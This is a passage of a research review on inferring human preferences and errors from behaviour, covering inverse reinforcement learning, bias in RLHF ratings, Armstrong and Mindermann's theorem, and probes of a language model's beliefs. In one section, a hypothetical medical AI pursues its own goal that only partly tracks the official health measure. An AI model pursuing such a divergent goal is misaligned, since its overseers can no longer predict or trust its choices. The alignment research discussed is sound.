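The observer could avoid most of this harm without a perfect model. In many cases, it did much better assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength than assuming noisy rationality. It also did better than under noisy rationality when it mistook one kind of myopia for the other, for example by assuming a small γ when the person was planning a fixed number of steps ahead.

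### Why a biased person can reveal more

When the observer knew exactly which bias a person had and how strong it was, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than it did from a rational person, given enough data. After 30 steps, the most informative people were optimists with ω = 3.16, followed by people with the illusion-of-control formula at n = 0.1 and noisily rational people with β = 10. (An n of 0.1 is really the opposite of an illusion of control. On the ice, it would lower the person's confidence of staying on course from 0.8 to 0.53.)

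Chan and colleagues explain this with *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing any behaviour, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know the policy.

For example, a driver wants to move into a lane between two slower cars, and may care a little or a lot about keeping up speed. If both preferences are equally likely, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from their behaviour. A myopic driver merges if they care a little about speed but swerves off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot, so the observer learns the full bit.

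The driving simulation had four possible weights on speed, so the observer started with two bits of uncertainty. The observer gained less than 0.01 bits when the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.8 bits when it planned five, and 1.0 when it planned three. We would expect these figures if only drivers with the largest weight swerved at five steps, and only those with the two largest weights swerved at three.

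Random errors can be informative for the same reason. Suppose one action is worth θ, which could be any whole number from 1 upwards, and the alternative is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices reveal nothing about θ. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2, and 95% if θ is 3. Each value of θ leads to a different frequency, so in principle the frequency identifies θ exactly.

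In practice, the observer would need many observations to tell similar frequencies apart. It would also need to know β, because a person with θ = 2 and β = 1 chooses the first action exactly as often as one with θ = 1 and β = 2.

The finding therefore describes the best case, because Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its most informative setting with perfect rationality. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. An observer can't choose how biased real people are, and rarely knows. In the driving experiments, a second inference method recovered the reward weights almost exactly when the driver looked three steps ahead, but poorly when the driver looked seven. Its search started from the true weights, so this is weak evidence that it could have found them unaided.

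Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act myopically on purpose when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work if they could all act myopically in the same way, but it would need tests with real people.

### Which mistakes in the model are harmless

The simulations cover a handful of biases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) looked for general conditions under which an observer with the wrong model still infers a usable reward function. They assume unlimited data and consider two standards for what counts as usable. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, so a machine that optimises it perfectly does what the person wants. The stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the machine can find only a fairly good policy.

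An observer that assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard if the person's most likely action in every state is the best one, and every other action has some chance of occurring. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. The observer would meet the standard with someone who takes the best of three routes 50% of the time, one wrong route 45% of the time and the other 5%, even though nearly all their mistakes are the same one. The smoker from earlier is a problem because what they do most often isn't what they want.

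The only mistake this observer can make and still meet the stricter standard is a wrong value of β, which changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not the order of the policies. An observer that assumes perfect rationality can't meet either standard if its model is wrong in any way.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about what the person thinks their actions will do, loses both guarantees even if the person is noisily rational. The same is true for nearly any plausible model of behaviour, and it matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour can leave the reward function too ambiguous to work out how a noisily rational person with the same rewards but exponential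 discounting would act.

### Does a small mistake stay small?

An almost correct discount factor need not lead to an almost correct reward function, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions do, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

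They explain the result with a three-state environment in which the person can go straight to the destination or stop on the way. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows two reward functions for the longer route.

| Rewards on the longer route | Value if γ = 0.9 | Value if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 2 | 1.8 | 1.82 |
| 90, then −98 | 1.8 | 0.82 |

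With γ = 0.9, both reward functions make the longer route worth 1.8, so they predict the same behaviour and the observer can't tell them apart. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the first reward function still favours the longer route, while the second favours the direct one. An observer that chose the second would give bad advice.

The second reward function is implausible, since few people would gain 90 on one leg of a trip and lose 98 on the next. A smaller mistake, such as a discount factor of 0.901, would reverse the order only if the rewards were about ten times as large. Skalse and Abate note that their analysis is worst-case, so one such pair is enough to remove the guarantee, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might restore it. It is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true reward function.

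Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when data is limited. Someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee acts almost exactly like someone with the opposite preference, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. Their measure ignores how strong preferences are, so it counts this as the largest possible mistake, even though the person would hardly mind getting the wrong drink.

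Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first proved that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations, they could construct a person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. But this person departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to record, which would be an unlikely coincidence in practice.

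They then ruled out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if a change in the rewards makes an action less attractive, more of the same change can't make it attractive again. Under this assumption:

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ is the true reward parameter, θ̂ is the inferred one, and c measures the curvature. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real choices, given the true rewards. If someone takes one of two actions 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, D is about 0.026. If the model, given the smoker's real preferences, predicts smoking on 5 days out of 100 but the smoker actually smokes on 95, D is about 2.6, a hundred times larger. The smoker doesn't contradict the claim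 that small modelling errors are safe, because this error is large.

If behaviour barely depends on the rewards, c is close to zero and the formula guarantees very little. The far-sighted driver who always merges is an extreme case, because even with a perfect model of the person, we can't infer a preference that doesn't affect what they do.

Hong and colleagues also showed that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or in the person's beliefs about their actions. But the constant of proportionality can be very large. With four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their formula gives an upper limit of 8.9 for D, more than three times the smoker's D. The formula alone therefore does little to rule out a large D for the kind of mistake in the three-state example.

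Their experiments are more reassuring. In every test, the error in the inferred reward was small when the model's predictions were close to the simulated person's behaviour. In three grid worlds, the simulated people underestimated their chance of moving in an unintended direction or discounted the future too steeply. In versions of the Lunar Lander game, they misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning to play.

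Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that blended near-perfect play with increasing amounts of the imitated human play. The more human play a model included, the more accurate the inferred position of the landing pad was.

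This is good evidence that partial improvements help, but the test was fairly easy. The observer had to find a single number, and every improvement to its model moved it directly towards the right answer. Researchers who replace one theory of human error with another can't count on that. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that numerically close reward functions can still rank policies in opposite orders.

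The two groups' results are compatible. A slightly wrong model of the person usually does little harm when there is one unknown number and a single best answer, but it may do a great deal of harm when the reward function can take any form, as in the three-state example.

### When people rate a language model's answers

Companies infer rewards from human choices when they train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A *reward model*, which is a program that gives each answer a score, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. The usual formula for the choices is noisy rationality applied to two options:

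P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Developers normally use the same β for every comparison, which treats raters' errors as random. Random errors would average out over many ratings. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that errors don't average out if working conditions push raters' judgements in the same direction. Suppose raters choose the more soothing of two answers 40% of the time when rested and 80% when stressed. If they are stressed for 30% of the ratings, the soothing answer wins 52% of the time, and collecting more ratings would not correct this. The paper proposes ways to test for such an effect but has no data on whether it occurs.

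*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that individual raters are inconsistent when they score the same or very similar material more than once. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A set of harmfulness ratings included three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, a rater's two scores for such a pair were more than 30 points apart.

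The less consistent half of the raters scored requests as, on average, 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of the requests.

It's unclear whether the remaining verdicts were better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the method may partly select for strict raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters or giving them less weight would improve a reward model.

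Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried a different remedy, which is to change β for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k[t − D]))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls once D exceeds it. In the larger of their two experiments, k was 30 and t was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 therefore gets a β of almost 1, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts a coin toss whatever the two scores are, so the comparison has little influence on the reward model.

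Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward model scores the correct answer 1.1 points below the biased one. If β is instead 0.05 for the three biased choices and 1 for the correct one, the model scores the correct answer about 2.5 points above the biased one.

No single value of β could achieve this, for the same reason that no positive β could reveal the smoker's wish to quit. Lowering β for every rating of a question that tends to provoke bias wouldn't help either, because the correct choices would lose as much weight as the biased ones. Horter and colleagues confirmed this on 205 questions about eight biases. The trained model chose the correct answer 9% of the time when β depended only on the question, about the same as with a fixed β, and 55% of the time when β depended on the rater's response.

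The larger experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first number or idea they encounter. Horter and colleagues turned each case into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who mostly chose the biased one. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small language model. It chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, and the table shows how often it did so afterwards.

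| Simulated ratings that favour the biased answer | Fixed β | β varies with the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When most ratings favoured the biased answer, the language model trained with a fixed β learned to give that answer almost every time. Varying β prevented this, and the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

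The average of 67.6% combines very different results for different biases. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by no more than one point for the four on which the judge was close to guessing. The method therefore depends on a judge that can already recognise the bias. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong.

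In the main comparison on the 205 questions, varying β raised the share of correct answers from about 10% to 49.2%, but guessing between the two options would give 50%, and there were only 21 test questions. In both experiments, Horter and colleagues compared their method only with the untrained model and with fixed or random values of β, so we don't know whether it works better than discarding the choices that the judge finds suspicious.

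The method also makes less use of biases than Chan and colleagues' observer could. That observer has a correct model of how a bias changes behaviour, so it can infer the preference behind a biased choice. Horter and colleagues' program mostly ignores a choice once the judge has labelled it biased. This is safer when nobody has an exact model of the bias, but it discards any information the choice might have provided.

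Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which of people's stated preferences count may be paternalistic, but they argue that it is justified where decades of experiments have shown that people reason badly. Their argument is easiest to accept for questions with a correct answer, like all those in their tests. But raters also judge answers to questions that have none. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one rater scored the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. Either score could be what the rater really thinks, and a judge would have no correct answer to compare them with.

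## Can behaviour alone show what someone wants and how they err?

All the observers so far assumed something about how people err, and a wrong assumption could lead them to infer the wrong preferences. Learning the errors from behaviour as well would be safer. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both preferences and errors, however much of it the observer sees.

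Someone who always chooses cake when offered cake or salad might prefer cake, which is what most people would conclude. Someone who prefers salad but reliably picks the worse option would make the same choices, and so would someone with no preference who reaches for the cake by reflex.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
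| Perverse salad-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake, whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict that the person will choose cake every time, but they call for different kinds of help. A host should serve cake to the first person and salad to the second, and needn't worry about the third.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if

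p(R) = π

They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer can then predict every action and would learn nothing from watching longer. The only remaining task is to split π into its two parts.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, only certain combinations of reward function and planner, such as a love of salad together with competence.

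Observing the person in new situations doesn't help, because π already includes what they would do in them. If the cake is on a high shelf, the cake-lover and the perverse salad-lover both fetch a chair, even though this is the worst thing the salad-lover could do. Asking them what they want doesn't help either, because answering is also an action. The perverse salad-lover will say "cake", because saying "salad" might get them what they want.

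A machine can't make up for not knowing what a person wants by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. Suppose one dish is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which. Serving the wrong dish loses 2. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever dish the person likes, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

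Inverse reinforcement learning also has two milder kinds of ambiguity. The first is scale. Rewards of 20 for cake and 10 for salad lead a competent person to the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0, and a helper who uses the wrong numbers does no harm because both rank the dishes in the same order. The second comes from seeing too few situations. If the cafe never sells fruit, the person's choices can't show where fruit ranks, but an observer can find out by offering some. If an agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments removes this second ambiguity. But watching more environments can't distinguish the cake-lover from the perverse salad-lover, who makes the same choices in all of them.

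### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Theorists call results like this No Free Lunch theorems because they show that a learner cannot conclude anything without making assumptions. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in any way, but "add two each time" is a short rule that fits, so we expect 10. The same preference might favour the cake-lover over the perverse salad-lover.

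Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then construct three planner–reward pairs that fit any policy π:

- **(p_π, 0).** The planner returns π whatever the rewards, and every reward is zero.
- **(p_g, R_π).** The planner is "greedy", meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
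- **(−p_g, −R_π).** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

They call these pairs degenerate because each one puts everything about the person into one half and leaves the other almost empty. Under these pairs, the smoker who regrets every cigarette either wants nothing, wants to do exactly what they do (including the regretting), or hates everything they do.

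To see why these pairs are simple, start with a program for any pair (p, R) that fits the person, including the sensible one. Running p on R gives π, so one short extra instruction turns the program into a program for π. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. This gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where K is the complexity and c is the length of the extra instructions. If the sensible pair takes a million symbols and the instructions take a hundred, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,100. The same holds when (p, R) is the simplest pair of all, so the degenerate pairs are always within c of the minimum.

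A similar construction reverses the person's preferences. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs then cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For any true explanation of someone's behaviour, there is another that fits the same behaviour but in which they want the exact opposite. It is longer by little more than two minus signs, one reversing what the person wants and the other reversing how they pursue it. A machine that acted on this second explanation would work towards whatever the person most wants to avoid.

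A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes many pages. Switching from one language to another changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but there is no limit on how large that amount can be. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above never add more than c. Ordinary programming languages should qualify, since finding the action with the highest reward takes a short loop and reversing a sign takes a character or two. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and they rely on intuition for how small c has to be.

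Even a small c can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. A pair that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable, even though 20 bits is a tiny part of any program for human behaviour. This difference would let Occam's razor identify the person's preferences only if the shorter pair were reliably the correct one. But which pair is shorter can depend on the observer's programming language. One language may have a short instruction for maximising rewards and another for minimising penalties, and the choice between them has nothing to do with what the person wants.

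Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Penalising running time counts against (p_g, R_π), because the greedy planner has to work out what π does once for every available action, but not against (p_π, 0), which runs π only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but mixtures of them can still meet the requirement. For example, one could suppose that the person acts from reflex on weekdays, and that at weekends they greedily maximise a reward for doing whatever they do.

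### What remains a conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over it. They give three informal arguments for this.

First, a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument, so any particular explanation includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, people have thought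 about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate it from human preferences.

The sensible explanation is surely complicated, but so is human behaviour. If people really have goals and plan how to reach them, describing the goals and the planning may be the shortest way to describe what people do. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, which is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The long history of failure is also weak evidence. Nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to work from, so philosophers and economists had to predict behaviour and interpret it at the same time.

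The second argument is the most convincing. A program for a sensible explanation has to generate the person's behaviour and also specify how far each action falls short of the best one. The degenerate pairs rate every action the same, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program. A program for a sensible explanation will therefore be longer than one for a degenerate pair, unless the sensible ratings follow from the behaviour in some simple way.

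Even if the conjecture is false and a sensible explanation is the shortest of all, the sign reversal still produces an opposite explanation that is almost as short.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what "is" can't tell us what "ought" to be without a further premise. Behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought". They call the missing premises *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that the observer can't deduce from observations.

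The need for them shows up in Bayes' rule. To use a policy as evidence about rewards, the observer must know how probable that policy is under each reward function:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, so it has no value until someone specifies P(p), the probability of each planner.

Suppose the observer thinks that 98% of people are competent, 1% are perverse and 1% take cake by reflex. A person who prefers cake then takes it with probability 0.99, and a person who prefers salad takes cake with probability 0.02. If the two preferences are equally likely at first, seeing the person choose cake raises the probability that they prefer cake from 0.5 to 0.99/1.01 ≈ 0.98. If the observer instead thinks competence and perversity are equally common, the probability stays at 0.5. The person always takes cake, so a thousand more choices wouldn't change either probability.

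Every method in the earlier sections relies on normative assumptions, such as noisy rationality or Evans and colleagues' decision to treat undiscounted utilities as a person's real preferences. These assumptions can be simple even when the preferences they reveal are complicated. For example, "people usually choose what they prefer" is a single sentence, but applied to a lifetime of choices it would yield a very detailed reward function.

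The comparison with Hume isn't exact. What someone wants seems to be a fact about their mind, but what ought to happen may not be. Better evidence about the mind might therefore settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. It probably wouldn't settle others, such as which of the smoker's conflicting desires a helper should serve.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had raised a similar problem in a 2015 essay. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem*, because it removes every practical obstacle, and said it was still wide open.

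Christiano's essay explains why a machine would need to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. If it only has to perform as well as an expert, it can copy the expert, and a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model also copies the expert's mistakes. To do better than people at what they are trying to do, the machine has to know which parts of their behaviour to copy, and it can only work that out with a model of their mistakes, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

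Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model, because it selects models for predictive accuracy, and every pair that fits π predicts equally well. Christiano also suspects that describing how people depart from rationality is no easier than describing their behaviour completely. In a principled sense, the human brain might optimise for reproductive success, which isn't what a helper is looking for. He worries that advances in cognitive science may show that the question was never well defined.

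He accepts that the problem is solvable in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. Designing a city or running a company doesn't meet those conditions, partly because the feedback is slower and less clear. Most drivers who take a wrong turn soon find out and would agree that it was a mistake, but the residents of a city may argue for decades about whether a road should have gone through it.

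### How people and economists manage

People infer each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. The infants who fetched a dropped marker but left a thrown one presumably had some of these assumptions at 18 months.

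Shared assumptions explain why people agree, but they don't guarantee that people are right. We have some reason to trust these assumptions, because the observer and the observed have similar minds. Someone who has eaten a doughnut against their better judgement knows how that feels. The assumptions are less reliable when the two people differ more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

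Economists approach this more formally, by assuming limits on what the agent might believe and want. These limits often let them infer a single reward function from the agent's choices, which they call *identification*. Rawat and Rust describe the usual restrictions in their review.

Some restriction is necessary because there are more unknowns than data. In a problem with three states and two actions, a policy consists of three independent probabilities, one for each state. The observer has to use these to infer six rewards, a discount factor, and twelve numbers describing the agent's beliefs about where each action leads.

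Economists usually begin by assuming *rational expectations*: the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match the real frequencies. The observer can then estimate the twelve numbers from data. Researchers often assume a discount factor too. Finally, they assume the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, such as zero for doing nothing. This leaves three unknown rewards, which the three probabilities are just enough to determine.

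As with the smoker, the odds of choosing one action over another give the difference in their values. With β = 1, someone who takes cake 88% of the time and salad 12% of the time must value cake more than salad by log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. If we anchor salad's value at 0, cake's value is about 2.

The result depends heavily on the anchor, and the data can't show whether the anchor is right. Rawat and Rust point out that a trivial reward function, r(s,a) = log P(a|s), fits any behaviour perfectly. It rewards people for doing whatever they tend to do, so it is the economists' counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. It fails when circumstances change. If a woman walks to the market square every Saturday to shop, the trivial reward function gives each step of the walk a high reward because she takes it so reliably. If the market then moves across town, the function predicts that she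 will keep walking to the empty square.

An observer who saw her before and after the move could tell that she wanted the market. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments determines an agent's rewards, up to an added constant, if the consequences of its actions differ sufficiently between the two. Other studies have found that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an economist can make them without knowing which one is right.

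Researchers can also assume what someone wants and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. By also limiting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could infer how players thought the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning. Reddy and colleagues took the same approach, using tasks with known goals to infer people's beliefs about the controls. But if a player serves to a particular side to spare a sore shoulder, researchers using this method will attribute the choice to a mistaken belief.

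None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the economists' results depend on the normative assumption that the agent is rational. The woman who follows the market could hate markets and always do what she likes least. Economists are surely right to ignore this possibility, but they can't rule it out from her walks alone.

### Predicting a rational agent in a new setting

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in every situation, while real observers have seen the person in only some. With AI systems in mind, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new setting. They simplified the problem in other ways, assuming that the agent acts optimally, that the observer knows its goal, and that the agent correctly understands the effects of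 its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the existing data, 40% of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and treatment B for all of them. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. If all patients then take another drug that brings their blood pressure to that level, the AI's choice depends on what it believes would happen to the other 60%, and the data contain nothing about that. They construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far but lead to opposite choices.

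| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The observer can still put limits on the success rates. B works for the 40% of patients who have that blood pressure anyway, so its success rate with the second drug must be between 40% and 100%. For A, the range is 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the ranges would be 90–100% for B and 45–55% for A, and the AI would certainly choose B.

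Their general theorem states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision if the change fixes certain variables at known values. If the AI knows only that the setting has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't reveal whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, because any behaviour is compatible with the belief that they are. Fair here means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

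More realistic assumptions widen the limits. In the example, the AI may believe that B is worse than A by up to 40 percentage points. If the AI pursues a goal of its own, and the observer knows only that this goal is met at least 90% of the time when the official measure indicates health, the limit rises to 64 points. With no known connection between that goal and the official measure, it rises to 100. If the AI is boundedly rational and ignores small differences in value, the observer can rule out a decision only when another one is better by more than the AI ignores.

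These results don't involve irrationality, so the difficulty they raise is separate from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. Someone who has eaten lunch with a friend for years may know the friend's tastes perfectly but still be unable to predict what the friend would order after a diabetes diagnosis. That depends on what the friend believes about food and diabetes, which the person would not have learned from their earlier lunches.

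### An experiment with role-playing agents

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tried to measure how much behaviour reveals about different parts of an agent's mind. They report that a program could identify agents' motivations almost perfectly but their "belief systems" only about a third of the time. It is hard to conclude from this that wants are easier to infer than beliefs, because of the agents and categories the study used.

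Starace and Soule created their agents by instructing Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play 36 characters exploring a grid full of encounters. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", which were the moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil. These alignments are values rather than beliefs about how things are, so the study doesn't test whether an observer can infer a factual belief, such as that there is milk in the fridge.

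The researchers trained neural networks on episodes labelled with the right answer and tested them on others.

| | Motivation | Moral alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 11% |
| Best accuracy | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Information recovered | 1.95 of 2.00 bits | 0.52 of 3.17 bits |

The definitions explain part of the difference. A character motivated by speed takes as few actions as possible and one motivated by wealth gathers resources, so these motivations are almost descriptions of behaviour. Behaviour reveals a moral alignment less directly, because a character may help a stranger out of kindness or in the hope of a favour.

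The low score for alignments may also be partly due to the language model playing its characters poorly. In one encounter, a prison warden offered a Chaotic Evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule say that such behaviour was widespread and probably came from the model's safety training. If an evil character behaves well, no observer could tell that it is evil, so failing to identify it isn't evidence about the limits of inference. The trained networks also did worse on behaviour generated by other language models.

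The researchers had assigned the character's motivation and values in each of the over 7,000 episodes the networks learned from, so they could supply the right answers. Nobody can label a real person's behaviour this way without first solving the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem concerns observers who see only behaviour. *Learning human preferences* defines *black-box* knowledge of an agent as knowledge of its policy, and *white-box* knowledge as also including its internal workings. Two agents with the same policy can work differently inside, so an observer with white-box knowledge may be able to distinguish explanations that fit the behaviour equally well.

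Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

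If Alice were a program, her code could settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was *below* one half. But this works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no labels, so an observer would have to find out what each one represents.

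Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attempted something similar in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using a language model, whose internal signals researchers can record in full. They recorded 3,194 decisions as gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They wanted to know whether each bad move came from a mistaken belief about the situation, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to act on correct beliefs and preferences.

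To estimate its beliefs, they trained *probes*, which are small programs that predict from the model's internal activity where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. To estimate its preferences, they fitted a value for each state to the model's own choices, using noisy rationality with β = 1. They then split the expected loss from each move into two parts:

expected loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the state

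The belief–action gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given the estimated belief. The other part is the value the agent would gain by knowing the true state before choosing.

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the model is in a cell where moving up is worth 1 and moving down is worth 0, and 0.2 that it is in a cell where these values are reversed. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and moving down has an expected value of 0.2, so if the model moves down, the belief–action gap is 0.6. If the model knew which cell it was in, it could always get 1, so that knowledge is worth another 0.2, and the total expected loss from moving down is 0.8.

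Okcu and colleagues compared moves that the model had to make immediately with moves that it made after writing out its reasoning.

| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After the model reasoned, its moves agreed better with its estimated beliefs and preferences, although those beliefs had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the model sometimes fails because it does not use information it has. In the three clearest cases, it walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked.

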